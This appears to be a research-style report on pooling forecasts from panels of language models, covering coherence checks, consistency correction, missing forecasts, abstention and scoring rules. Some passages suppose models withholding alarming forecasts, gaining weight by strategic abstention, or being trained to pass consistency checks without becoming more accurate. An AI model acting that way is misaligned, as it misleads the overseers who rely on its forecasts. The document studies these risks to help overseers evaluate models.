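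Even in this task, coherence was sometimes misleading. Four participants answered 0.50 to everything, which was coherent but had an average error of about 0.25. Under the strictest weighting, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of these four. Confident mistakes cause the same problem, since a student who is certain that Aldrin was first on the Moon is as coherent as one who is certain that Armstrong was.

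Some early studies found no consistent link between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues attribute this to small samples and a measure of incoherence that let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein have since developed a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of coherence (*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, 2025). The general-knowledge results suggest that such a test would be better at identifying good reasoners than at identifying people who know a particular subject.

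For an AI panel, asking each question in a fresh session is equivalent to keeping the statements far apart. Instructing a model to be consistent makes it easier for an uninformed model to look informed.

### Ten checks on language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more coherent AI models forecast more accurately. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 generated from news articles, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote logically related questions, such as a question's opposite or two questions joined by "and". Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, answered each question in a separate query, and some models answered both with and without written reasoning.

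Paleka and colleagues measured a contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker that pays according to the logarithmic score. This measure gives more weight to contradictions near 0 or 1 than Andrews and Sarkar's does. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its opposite 0.60, the profit is 0.01. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.11, the probabilities still add up to 1.10, but the profit is 0.057.

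The table shows the correlation between each check and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The third column, which is not from the paper, shows whether a forecaster who always answered 0.5 would pass each check.

| Check | Rule | Always 0.5 passes | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P and "not P" sum to 1 | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
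| Paraphrase | two wordings of P get the same number | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
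| Conditional | P × "Q if P" = "P and Q" | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | the same rule for three events | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 0.5 had the highest correlations. This fits the student results, where a check that an uninformed person could pass by answering 0.5 was a poor measure of knowledge. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where the "but" check had a correlation of only 0.20.

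The highest correlations deserve some caution because they come from fewer than 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without written reasoning, and 0.92 is the highest result from ten checks. General ability probably explains part of the relationship. The forecasters' error rates on a standard knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. All of these models are now old, but Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship across 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

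A model that was strong for its time could still make inconsistent forecasts. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the opposites checks on market questions. Across all the checks and both sets of questions, its failure rate ranged from 18% to 66%.

### Correcting one model's forecasts

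Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, generates questions related to the original, asks the model for probabilities on all of them, and finds the coherent set of probabilities that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers. It returns only the corrected forecast for the original question. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, so they tested the program on GPT-4o-mini with three checks and repeated the procedure up to four times. Without correction, the model's Brier score on the news questions was 0.185 and its average violation across the ten checks was 0.030.

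| Check used for correction | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds | Average violation after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.046 |
| Paraphrase | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.026 |
| Opposites and paraphrase | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.031 |
| Expected evidence | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.017 |

Correcting for opposites reduced the average contradiction between them from 0.036 to 0.004, but the model became less accurate and its violations of the "and" rule rose from 0.006 to 0.035.

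The loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the guarantee for projection. The guarantee covers the total score on all the related questions, but Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question. If GPT-4o-mini forecast the reversed questions less accurately than the originals, as seems likely, correction would have made the scored forecasts worse.

The gain from paraphrases may just be the usual benefit of averaging several answers. The expected-evidence check gave the largest gain, possibly because it makes the model consider a related event. Paleka and colleagues concluded that none of the corrections reliably improved accuracy, although they had expected this check to help. The differences are small, and each comes from one model.

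The corrected forecasts may still contradict each other, because the program pairs each question with newly generated ones. For example, if three successive paraphrases get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the program moves the first to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, so the two differ.

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that developers can compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. They warn that training models to pass such checks might make them consistent without making them more accurate. As one safeguard, they suggest a second AI system that looks for checks the model is likely to fail.

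### Probabilities recovered from inside a model

A model's stated probabilities might be less coherent than the information it uses to produce them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested this in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* with questions about dice rolls, whose true probabilities are known. They used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, from the small open model Gemma 2 9B.

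Zhu and colleagues trained a separate network to compress each question's embedding into ten numbers and then reconstruct it. They also required that reversing the sign of the first number produce the embedding of the opposite question. Because the log-odds of an event and its opposite differ only in sign, they read the first number as the model's log-odds for the event. They did not use the true probabilities in training.

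On 480 new questions, they compared the recovered probabilities with the ones the model stated.

| | Average gap between the sum and 1 | Mean squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then divided by their sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from the embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent but no more accurate, and the small increase in their error could be chance. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum made them just as coherent and did not improve accuracy either. Projection could not have increased the total error on these questions, because the true probabilities are coherent. Dividing by the sum doesn't have the same guarantee. If a model gives a statement and its opposite probabilities of 0 and 0.10, dividing changes them to 0 and 1, while projection changes them to 0.45 and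 0.55.

Accuracy improved when Zhu and colleagues let the model see both questions together and reason before answering. This gave the model a better chance both to work out the answer and to make its numbers agree.

### Panels of language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested CAP or coherence weighting on a panel of language models that all forecast the same events. The closest is Kotawala's experiment with specialists, but only one model forecast each question. Whether the human results carry over to AI panels is therefore unknown.

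The gains from correcting capable models may be smaller than those from correcting people. Correcting each person's forecasts lowered the average Brier score by between 0.021 and 0.061 in the five human panels. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model Andrews and Sarkar tested, the guaranteed gain is less than 0.0001 over a set of 14 forecasts. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, it is at least 0.0028 per forecast. The actual gains could be larger, but measuring them would require an experiment with resolved questions.

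Projection helped most on the stock panel because few students had judged the same complex event, so the estimates had to draw on their answers to other questions. This suggests that projection will add less for an overseer, who can usually ask every model every question, unless the models decline to answer many of them.

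## What a missing forecast means and how to pool around it

When a model gives no forecast, the simplest response is to average the others, which gives the same result as filling the gap with their average. Even this method therefore assumes something about the missing forecast, as does every other way of pooling around a gap. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why the forecast is missing.

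### Kinds of missing forecast

A missing forecast is an abstention only if the model declined to give one. The table shows several replies a model might give when asked for the probability of B.

| Reply | Missing forecast? | Abstention? | What the overseer learns about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | no | the model thinks B as likely as not, or is guessing |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | no | no | limits, but no single number |
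| A statement that it cannot estimate B | yes | yes | perhaps that the model lacks information |
| A refusal to discuss the topic | yes | yes | little, because the topic triggered the refusal |
| Text without a readable probability | yes | no | nothing until the overseer asks again |

A forecaster may answer 0.5 because they know a coin is fair or because they know nothing about the event. Predd and colleagues mention that supporters of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for representing belief, object that a probability cannot distinguish the two cases. Forecasters who may abstain can keep 0.5 for cases like the coin. If two models put the chance of an accident at 0.02 and 0.03, a third with no information raises the average to 0.183 if it answers 0.5 but leaves it at 0.025 if it abstains.

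A wide interval is more informative than an abstention. If Models 1 and 2 give B probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, and Model 3 gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the overseer can average the lower ends and the upper ends separately to get a range of 0.27 to 0.47.

Douven's experiment shows how often a model's first reply can be unusable for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

| Model | Problem with the first reply | Share of statements | Still missing after retries |
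|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | no readable probability | 88% | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | no readable probability | 66% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | number without the required label | 46% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | refused as politically sensitive | 22.6% | 2 |

Twelve forecasts (0.4%) stayed missing, including three from Claude Opus 4.6 and one each from two other models. An overseer who took the first replies as final would have left Gemini Flash out of the average for about 183 of the 208 statements because of formatting alone.

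Forecasts recovered by retrying may differ slightly from those the models would otherwise have produced, since a retry rewords the request and even irrelevant changes can shift a model's probabilities. An overseer who retries should record which forecasts came from retries.

Dropping every question with a gap discards many forecasts on a large panel, because one missing forecast removes all the other forecasts for that question. When Douven did this for one analysis, the 12 missing forecasts removed 12 of the 208 statements, or 5.8%.

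### Whether silence shows ignorance

The usual reason for leaving out a silent model is that it has nothing to contribute. As an argument, this has four premises:

1. The model chose not to answer.
2. It did so because it has no information about the event.
3. A model without information about an event should not affect the panel's forecast for it.
4. Leaving the model out of the average gives it no effect.

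Douven's record shows that the first premise is often false. It also shows that the second premise can be false when the first is true, because Llama refused certain topics and then produced forecasts on most of them. The second premise is also doubtful for Model 3, whose other answers give considerable information about B.

Models seem to differ greatly in how well their abstentions track ignorance. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had one version that included the right answer and another that replaced it with a wrong one, and both versions offered an option to abstain. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on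 average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models. A small increase is partly to be expected, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't tell that it is missing.

The same results imply that when the right option was there and the model answered, ChatGPT Astra was right about 92% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 about 59% and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol about 58%. Sonnet abstained on 48.5% of these questions and Sol on 0.2%. Astra's abstentions therefore seem to have removed most of the questions it would have got wrong, while Sonnet's made its answers little more reliable than those of a model that almost never abstained. A program generated the questions, no Arctic expert checked them, and they concern published findings, not future events. Still, the results suggest that an overseer has to learn what abstention means for each model separately.

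The third premise is reasonable for a single model, but less so for a panel of models with similar training. If a model that usually forecasts well reports that it has too little information, the others may be guessing, so the overseer has some reason to trust their forecasts less.

The fourth premise holds for a single event, in the sense that leaving out a missing forecast doesn't change the average of the others. It fails for linked events, where leaving one out can make the average incoherent even if every model is coherent, as it does for Models 1 and 3.

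### Missing at random and informative silence

Suppose three models would put the chance of an accident at a plant at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Their average is 0.083. If the third model gives no forecast, the average of the other two is 0.025, and an overseer who orders an inspection at 0.05 or above would not order one. The logarithmic pool falls less, from 0.051 to 0.025, but also drops below the threshold.

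Whether this is a rare accident or a regular problem depends on why the third model gives no forecast. Statisticians call data missing at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing number, after accounting for everything observable, such as the topic and the model's other answers. A missing forecast is informative if that chance still depends on the number.

For example, suppose the third model assesses 100 plants and, if it answered every time, would give 90 of them 0.02 and the other 10 0.20, for an average of 0.038. If network failures delete one answer in ten regardless of its content, the missing forecasts also average about 0.038, so the overseer can estimate them from the others. Suppose instead that the model declines to answer for about 5% of the low-risk plants and 80% of the high-risk ones, perhaps because its developer trained it to avoid alarming statements.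 The forecasts it gives then average 0.024, and the ones it withholds average 0.135. Filling the gaps with the average of the forecasts it gives would understate the missing ones, on average, by a factor of more than five.

The overseer cannot learn this from the forecasts that the model gives, but can ask again, as Douven did, and compare the recovered forecasts with those the model gave at first. Once enough events have resolved, the overseer can also check how often they happened when the model's forecast was missing. If about 13% of the plants for which the model gave no forecast had accidents, compared with 2% of the others, 0.135 is a sensible stand-in for its next missing forecast. Using it would raise the three-model accident panel's average from 0.025 to 0.062, which is high enough to order the inspection.

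Human forecasters also leave gaps that are not random. López-Pérez (2016), in *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey*, found that professional forecasters were less likely to reply to the bank's survey when uncertainty about the economy was higher. He concluded that it may not be appropriate to assume their forecasts are missing at random. If the less certain forecasters drop out, the panel can look most confident when confidence is least justified. Central Banking's news report on an earlier version of the study refers to this risk in its title, *Overconfident forecasters may be ‘overrepresented’ in ECB survey*.

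### Filling Model 3's gap

If Model 3 is coherent, its probability for B must be between 0.55 and 0.75, given its other answers. A probability of 0.55 would mean that B never happens without A, and 0.75 would mean that at least one of the two is certain to happen. The overseer can compare the results of common ways of filling in the missing forecast with this range.

| Method | Number that stands in for Model 3 | A | B | A and B | Coherent? |
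|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the gap | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.400 | no |
| Fill with 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.367 | 0.400 | no |
| Fill with the lower limit | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.383 | 0.400 | no |
| Lower limit, after correcting Model 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.408 | 0.375 | yes |
| Midpoint, after correcting Model 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.442 | 0.375 | yes |
| CAP | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.360 | 0.360 | yes |

Skipping the gap assumes that Model 3's forecast would have equalled the average of Models 1 and 2, which is 0.30, but this contradicts Model 3's own answers. Filling the gap with 0.5 assumes that Model 3 would have forecast 0.5 for B, which its answers also rule out. Filling with 0.5 also pulls every pooled forecast towards 0.5, so it isn't a neutral choice. In the accident example, the pooled forecast would be 0.183, compared with 0.083 if all three models had given forecasts.

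The methods that learn weights need a number from all 15 models, so Douven used another common stand-in, replacing each missing forecast with that model's average forecast on the training questions. This assumes that the unanswered question is typical of the ones the model answered. The choice hardly matters with 0.4% of the forecasts missing, but it would have mattered greatly with Gemini Flash's first replies, which left 88% of forecasts unreadable.

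Filling the gap with the lower limit is consistent with the forecasts Model 3 gave, but the average is still incoherent because Model 2's forecasts contradict each other. Moving Model 2's forecasts for B and "A and B" to 0.275 each removes the contradiction. The average for B is then (0.40 + 0.275 + 0.55)/3, or 0.408, and the average for "A and B" is 0.375. All three models' forecasts are now complete and coherent, so their average must be coherent too.

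The lower limit is the value in the range closest to the other models' forecasts, but nothing in Model 3's answers favours it over the rest of the range. If Model 3's forecasts treat B as equally likely with or without A, for instance, its probability for B would be 0.55/0.80, or 0.69. The overseer can avoid choosing a value by calculating the panel's forecast at both ends of the range. With Model 2 corrected, the panel's forecast for B lies between 0.408 and 0.475, a range a third as wide as Model 3's own. An overseer who takes precautions when the probability of B is above 0.30 would take them at any value in the panel's range.

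Using these bounds means assuming that Model 3 would have answered B coherently with its other answers. The evidence from separate sessions makes that doubtful for many models, and if a model's forecasts for A and "A and B" are noisy, the bounds will be noisy too. The bounds are also often too wide to help. If Model 3 had given A 0.50 and "A and B" 0.05, its probability for B could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55.

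CAP puts B at 0.36. It makes no explicit assumption about the missing forecast, because it measures distance only to the forecasts the models gave. However, a forecast of 0.36 from Model 3 would add no distance and leave the result unchanged, so CAP in effect treats a missing forecast as if it equaled the final one. For Model 3, 0.36 is well below the 0.55 that its own answers require.

### Taking silence as a set of possible forecasts

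Pettigrew's 2017 post *Aggregating abstaining experts* objects to CAP with a simpler case, in which the missing forecast can have only one value. Amira assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Benito assigns 0.2 and 0.6 to the first two and gives no forecast for the third, but the probabilities must sum to 1, so he is committed to 0.2 for it.

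| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with Benito's implied 0.2 included | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| CAP, without it | 0.2625 | 0.6125 | 0.125 |
| CAP, with each person's total influence equalised | 0.2533 | 0.6133 | 0.1333 |

Pettigrew argues that the result should not depend on whether Benito states a number that his other numbers already determine. CAP violates this condition because the sum includes three forecasts from Amira and only two from Benito. Dividing each person's distance by the number of forecasts they gave does not fix this, as the last row shows.

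His alternative replaces each expert with the set of all coherent forecasts that agree with what the expert said. Benito's set has one member. If Cleo gives a probability only for the first outcome, 0.5, her set contains every way of dividing the remaining 0.5 between the other two. The panel's forecast is the coherent forecast with the smallest total distance to the experts' sets, where the distance to a set is the average of the distances to its nearest and farthest members. For Cleo alone, the rule gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the middle of her set.

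Pettigrew conjectured that filling each expert's gaps in this way and then averaging would always give the same result as the full rule. For Amira and Cleo he reports the average after filling, which is 0.40, 0.425 and 0.175. But minimising the total distance he defines gives 0.40, 0.383 and 0.217, so the conjecture fails on his own example. The results differ because moving away from the middle of Cleo's set brings the forecast nearer to some members of the set but farther from others, and the formula's penalty for this is larger than it would be with a single filled-in forecast.

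For the three-model panel, the two procedures agree. Model 2's forecasts are incoherent, so no coherent forecast matches all of them, and the overseer has to correct them first. The rule then gives B a probability of 0.442, the same as filling in Model 3's missing forecast with the midpoint of its range.

The midpoint is not fully neutral, because it depends on how the overseer divides the outcomes into categories. Suppose the overseer splits the third outcome in Cleo's case into two. The midpoint of her set then divides 0.5 equally among three unanswered outcomes instead of two, so the probability of the second outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.167 although Cleo has said nothing new. Keeping the whole range avoids this but gives a less definite forecast.

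### Models that answer only some questions

The methods so far treat one set of questions at a time. An overseer who asks the same panel many questions and learns the outcomes as they arrive can also adjust the models' weights, while allowing for the questions that some models don't answer. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) gives a method for this. It calls a forecaster that answers only some questions a specialist, which is awake when it answers and asleep when it does not. In one example, sorting news articles into topics, each specialist is assigned one word and makes a prediction only when that word appears.

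Every model starts with the same weight, 1/N for a panel of N models. For each question, the overseer takes the weighted average p of the forecasts from the models that answered. When the outcome is known, each of those models' weights changes according to its own forecast pᵢ:

- if the event happened, wᵢ becomes wᵢ × pᵢ/p
- if it did not, wᵢ becomes wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p)

A model gains weight if it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the pool did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. Models that gave no forecast keep the same weight. Suppose the three-model panel forecasts event A, which happens, and then event B, which does not.

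| | Forecast for A | Weight after A | Forecast for B | Weight after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.333 | 0.40 | 0.289 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.286 | 0.20 | 0.330 |
| Model 3 | 0.80 | 0.381 | none | 0.381 |
| Pool | 0.70 | | 0.308 | |

The weights always sum to 1, so a model's weight, which starts at 1/N, can grow by at most a factor of N. Each time the model answers a question, its weight is multiplied by a factor whose logarithm is the amount by which the model's logarithmic score beat the pool's. Over all the questions a model answered, the pool's total logarithmic score can therefore be worse than that model's by at most ln N. For three models this is 1.10 in total, or 0.011 per question for a model that has answered 100.

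*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) extends the guarantee to other scores. For the Brier score, the largest possible shortfall is half of ln N, or 0.55 for three models, but the overseer has to combine the forecasts with a formula other than the weighted average.

Freund and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses which models answer, what they forecast and what happens, so forecasts don't have to be missing at random. But the guarantee compares the pool with each model only on the questions that model answered. It therefore still holds when the third model in the accident example gives no forecast and the pool misses its warning.

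The specialist method also implicitly fills in the missing number. The 2017 paper *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* explains that the method can be described as giving each forecaster that didn't answer the pool's own forecast, an idea it credits to Chernov and Vovk. The pool's forecast then depends on itself, but only one number satisfies this condition, and it is the weighted average of the forecasts from those that answered. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) combines temperature forecasts in the same way. CAP treats Model 3 similarly, except that it also accounts for the logical links between questions. The specialist method pools each question separately, so an overseer who uses it on linked questions still has to make the results coherent afterwards.

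If a company releases a new model after the panel has begun work, the overseer can use this device to treat the model as a specialist that was asleep until its release. The pool then has a guarantee against the new model from the day it joins, and the older models do not have to start again.

Because a model's weight does not change when it declines to answer, declining can also save it from losing weight. *Collaborative prediction with expert advice*, a 2016 paper, describes a related method in which each expert can learn when to give a forecast, and an expert can increase its weight considerably by choosing the right rounds. This is useful if the experts answer where they know most, but the weights then no longer measure how well they would do on every question. In the example, Model 3 ends with the largest weight partly because it gave no forecast for B. If it had answered 0.55, the lowest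 forecast consistent with its other answers, its weight would have fallen from 0.381 to 0.286 when B did not happen.

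## Scoring rules that allow a forecaster to abstain

In the specialist method, a model that declines to answer keeps its weight. An overseer can instead penalize abstention. The simplest rule gives each answer its Brier score and each abstention a fixed penalty c.

Suppose a model believes that an event has probability p. If it reports that belief, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

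A model that minimizes its expected penalty therefore answers when p(1 − p) is below c, the penalty for abstaining, and abstains when it is above c. The two options have the same expected penalty when the model's belief p is (1 ± √(1 − 4c))/2. If it answers, it still does best by reporting p, because the penalty for abstaining does not depend on the number it gives.

| Charge | Beliefs that go unreported |
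|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | none |
| 0.21 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 0.16 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 0.09 | between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 0 | all except 0 and 1 |

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.25, abstaining scores the same as answering 0.5. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read stock charts, notes that a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 is then indifferent between the two, and that with any higher penalty, answering 0.5 is the only best response.

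When the charge for abstaining is lower, the overseer gets less information. Suppose the three models' forecasts match their beliefs, and Model 3, which gave no forecast for B, has a belief of 0.65, the middle of the range that its other answers allow. At a charge of 0.17, the models abstain whenever their beliefs are between 0.22 and 0.78. Only Model 3's 0.80 for A and Model 2's 0.20 for B remain, and the overseer has no forecast for "A and B". The average for A rises from 0.70 to 0.80 because the models with moderate beliefs about A have abstained.

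When a model abstains, the overseer can still infer that its belief lies in the unreported range, which can be enough for a decision based on one model. If the overseer takes precautions whenever the probability of B is above 0.30, a charge of 0.21 works because a model that abstains must believe the probability is between 0.30 and 0.70. In general, the charge must be at least d(1 − d) for a decision threshold d. This does not work for a panel. At a charge of 0.21, Models 1 and 3 abstain on B and Model 2 answers 0.20, so the average of the three beliefs could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.53, and the overseer can't tell whether it is above 0.30.

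### Right-or-wrong answers

Many tests of AI models ask for an answer instead of a probability. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and the scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

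If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is above t. At t = 0.75, a model with confidence 0.7 expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering and should abstain. With confidence 0.8 it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer.

Other versions of the rule look different but lead to the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, shows that any three rewards reduce to a single threshold, as long as a correct answer earns more than abstaining and a wrong one earns no more than abstaining:

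t = (abstain − wrong)/(correct − wrong).

The idea comes from pattern recognition, where a machine may reject an item that it can't identify with enough confidence. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should reject an item when its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c of being right. For a yes-or-no event, that means abstaining when the probability of yes is between c and 1 − c.

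A rejection cost of 0.2 therefore makes the forecaster abstain over the same range of beliefs as a Brier penalty of 0.16, but the overseer learns less from the answers. Under Chow's rule the forecaster says only yes or no, so a belief of 0.88 leads to the same reply as one of 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), which extends this approach to predictions of numbers, lets the cost vary from case to case, so an overseer could set a higher cost for abstaining on more important questions.

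Chow also showed how many errors each additional abstention prevents. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, for example, the last answers a machine withholds are right about three times in four, so withholding four more prevents one error and loses three correct answers on average. The first abstentions prevent the most errors because they remove the answers most likely to be wrong.

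### A probability as an answer at every threshold

Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of threshold scores. Suppose that precautions against an event cost θ and prevent a loss of 1, so they are worth taking when the event's probability is above θ. An overseer who follows a forecast p wastes θ if p is above θ and the event doesn't happen, and loses 1 − θ more than necessary if p is at or below θ and the event happens. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls scores of this kind elementary and credits the mixture result to work from 1966 and 1989.

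The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of p incurs a penalty of θ at every threshold θ below p, and twice the total of these penalties is p². If the event happens, the corresponding calculation gives (1 − p)². The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Model 1's forecast of 0.40 for B and Model 2's forecast of 0.20 lead to different decisions only at thresholds between those two numbers. At a threshold of 0.30, an overseer who follows Model 1 wastes 0.30 if B doesn't happen, and one who follows Model 2 loses 0.70 if it does. Ehm and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who does better at every threshold does better under every proper score, but if the better forecaster varies with the threshold, the ranking can depend on the score.

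Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the rule from Kalai and colleagues is essentially one of these elementary scores. A model's decision to answer at t = 0.75 shows only whether its confidence is above or below 0.75. Asking again at 0.5 and 0.9 would place its confidence in one of four ranges, but only if the model follows the stated thresholds, and the small open models in Moon's tests barely did. If the model reports a probability instead, the overseer can compare it with any threshold.

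### Risk and coverage

When forecasters can abstain, the overseer needs two measures to describe each forecaster. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk as its average error on those cases. A forecaster can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions, and can reach full coverage by guessing, so neither measure alone is enough to rank forecasters.

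Traub and colleagues also define generalised risk, which divides the total error on the answered cases by the number of all cases, answered or not. A forecaster that never answers has a generalised risk of zero, so this measure also needs a penalty for abstaining before it can rank forecasters. Suppose one model answers 20% of the questions with an average Brier score of 0.05, and another answers all of them with an average of 0.15. With a penalty of 0.25 for each missing answer, the first model's overall average is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.21, so the second model is better. With a penalty of 0.16, the first model's average is 0.138, so the first model is better.

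Ravikumar shows the same reversal by rescoring published results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right when it answered | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 39% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
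| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 23% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| No answers at all | 0% | 0% | 100% | | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight models in the comparison, o1-preview ranked first at a threshold of 0.5 and fifth at 0.67, where Claude 3 Sonnet came first. That does not mean Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were better, since only 23% of them were right. Moon gives a formula that explains the result. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, a forecaster's gain over never answering is

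coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

No model was right more than 47% of the time when it answered, so every model would have done better at these thresholds by abstaining on every question. When accuracy is below the threshold, answering fewer questions only reduces the loss.

To avoid choosing one threshold, Traub and colleagues rank each system's answers by confidence, calculate the generalised risk at every possible cut-off, and average the results. The usual measure averages selective risk instead, which gives too much weight to confident mistakes. If one of four answers is wrong, the usual measure is 0.52 when the mistake was the most confident answer and 0.06 when it was the least confident. Their measure is 0.25 and 0.06 in the same two cases. Using their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of the six data sets they tested. But it requires an answer and a confidence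 for every question, including those a forecaster would have skipped, so an overseer can't calculate it for a panel that was free to abstain.

### Why no score rewards honest vagueness

A penalty for abstaining does not distinguish a model with good reason to forecast 0.5 from one that is guessing. If the penalty is below 0.25, both abstain. If it is above 0.25, the model with no information has no reason to reveal that and may as well answer 0.5. An overseer might hope to separate them with a score that lets forecasters report ranges, such as 0.2 to 0.8, and rewards those whose ranges match their beliefs.

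Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no strictly proper score exists for forecasters whose belief is a set of probabilities, and that a score can be proper for them only if it is the same for every forecast. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other report under every probability in the set, and strictly proper if the honest report also does better under at least one of those probabilities.

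The proof compares an exact report, such as 0.7, with the vaguest possible one, "anywhere from 0 to 1":

1. A forecaster with no idea must do at least as well by saying "0 to 1" as by saying 0.7, judged by every probability, including 0.7.
2. A forecaster who believes exactly 0.7 must do at least as well by saying 0.7 as by saying "0 to 1".
3. So at a probability of 0.7, the two reports have the same expected score, and a strictly proper score, which would need 0.7 to be better there, is impossible.

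The same comparison holds at every other probability, so the vague report always does as well as the honest exact one. Each report's expected score is a straight line when plotted against the event's probability. The line for 0.7 meets the line for "0 to 1" at 0.7 and never goes above it, since no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Two such lines must be identical, so the two reports get the same score whether or not the event happens.

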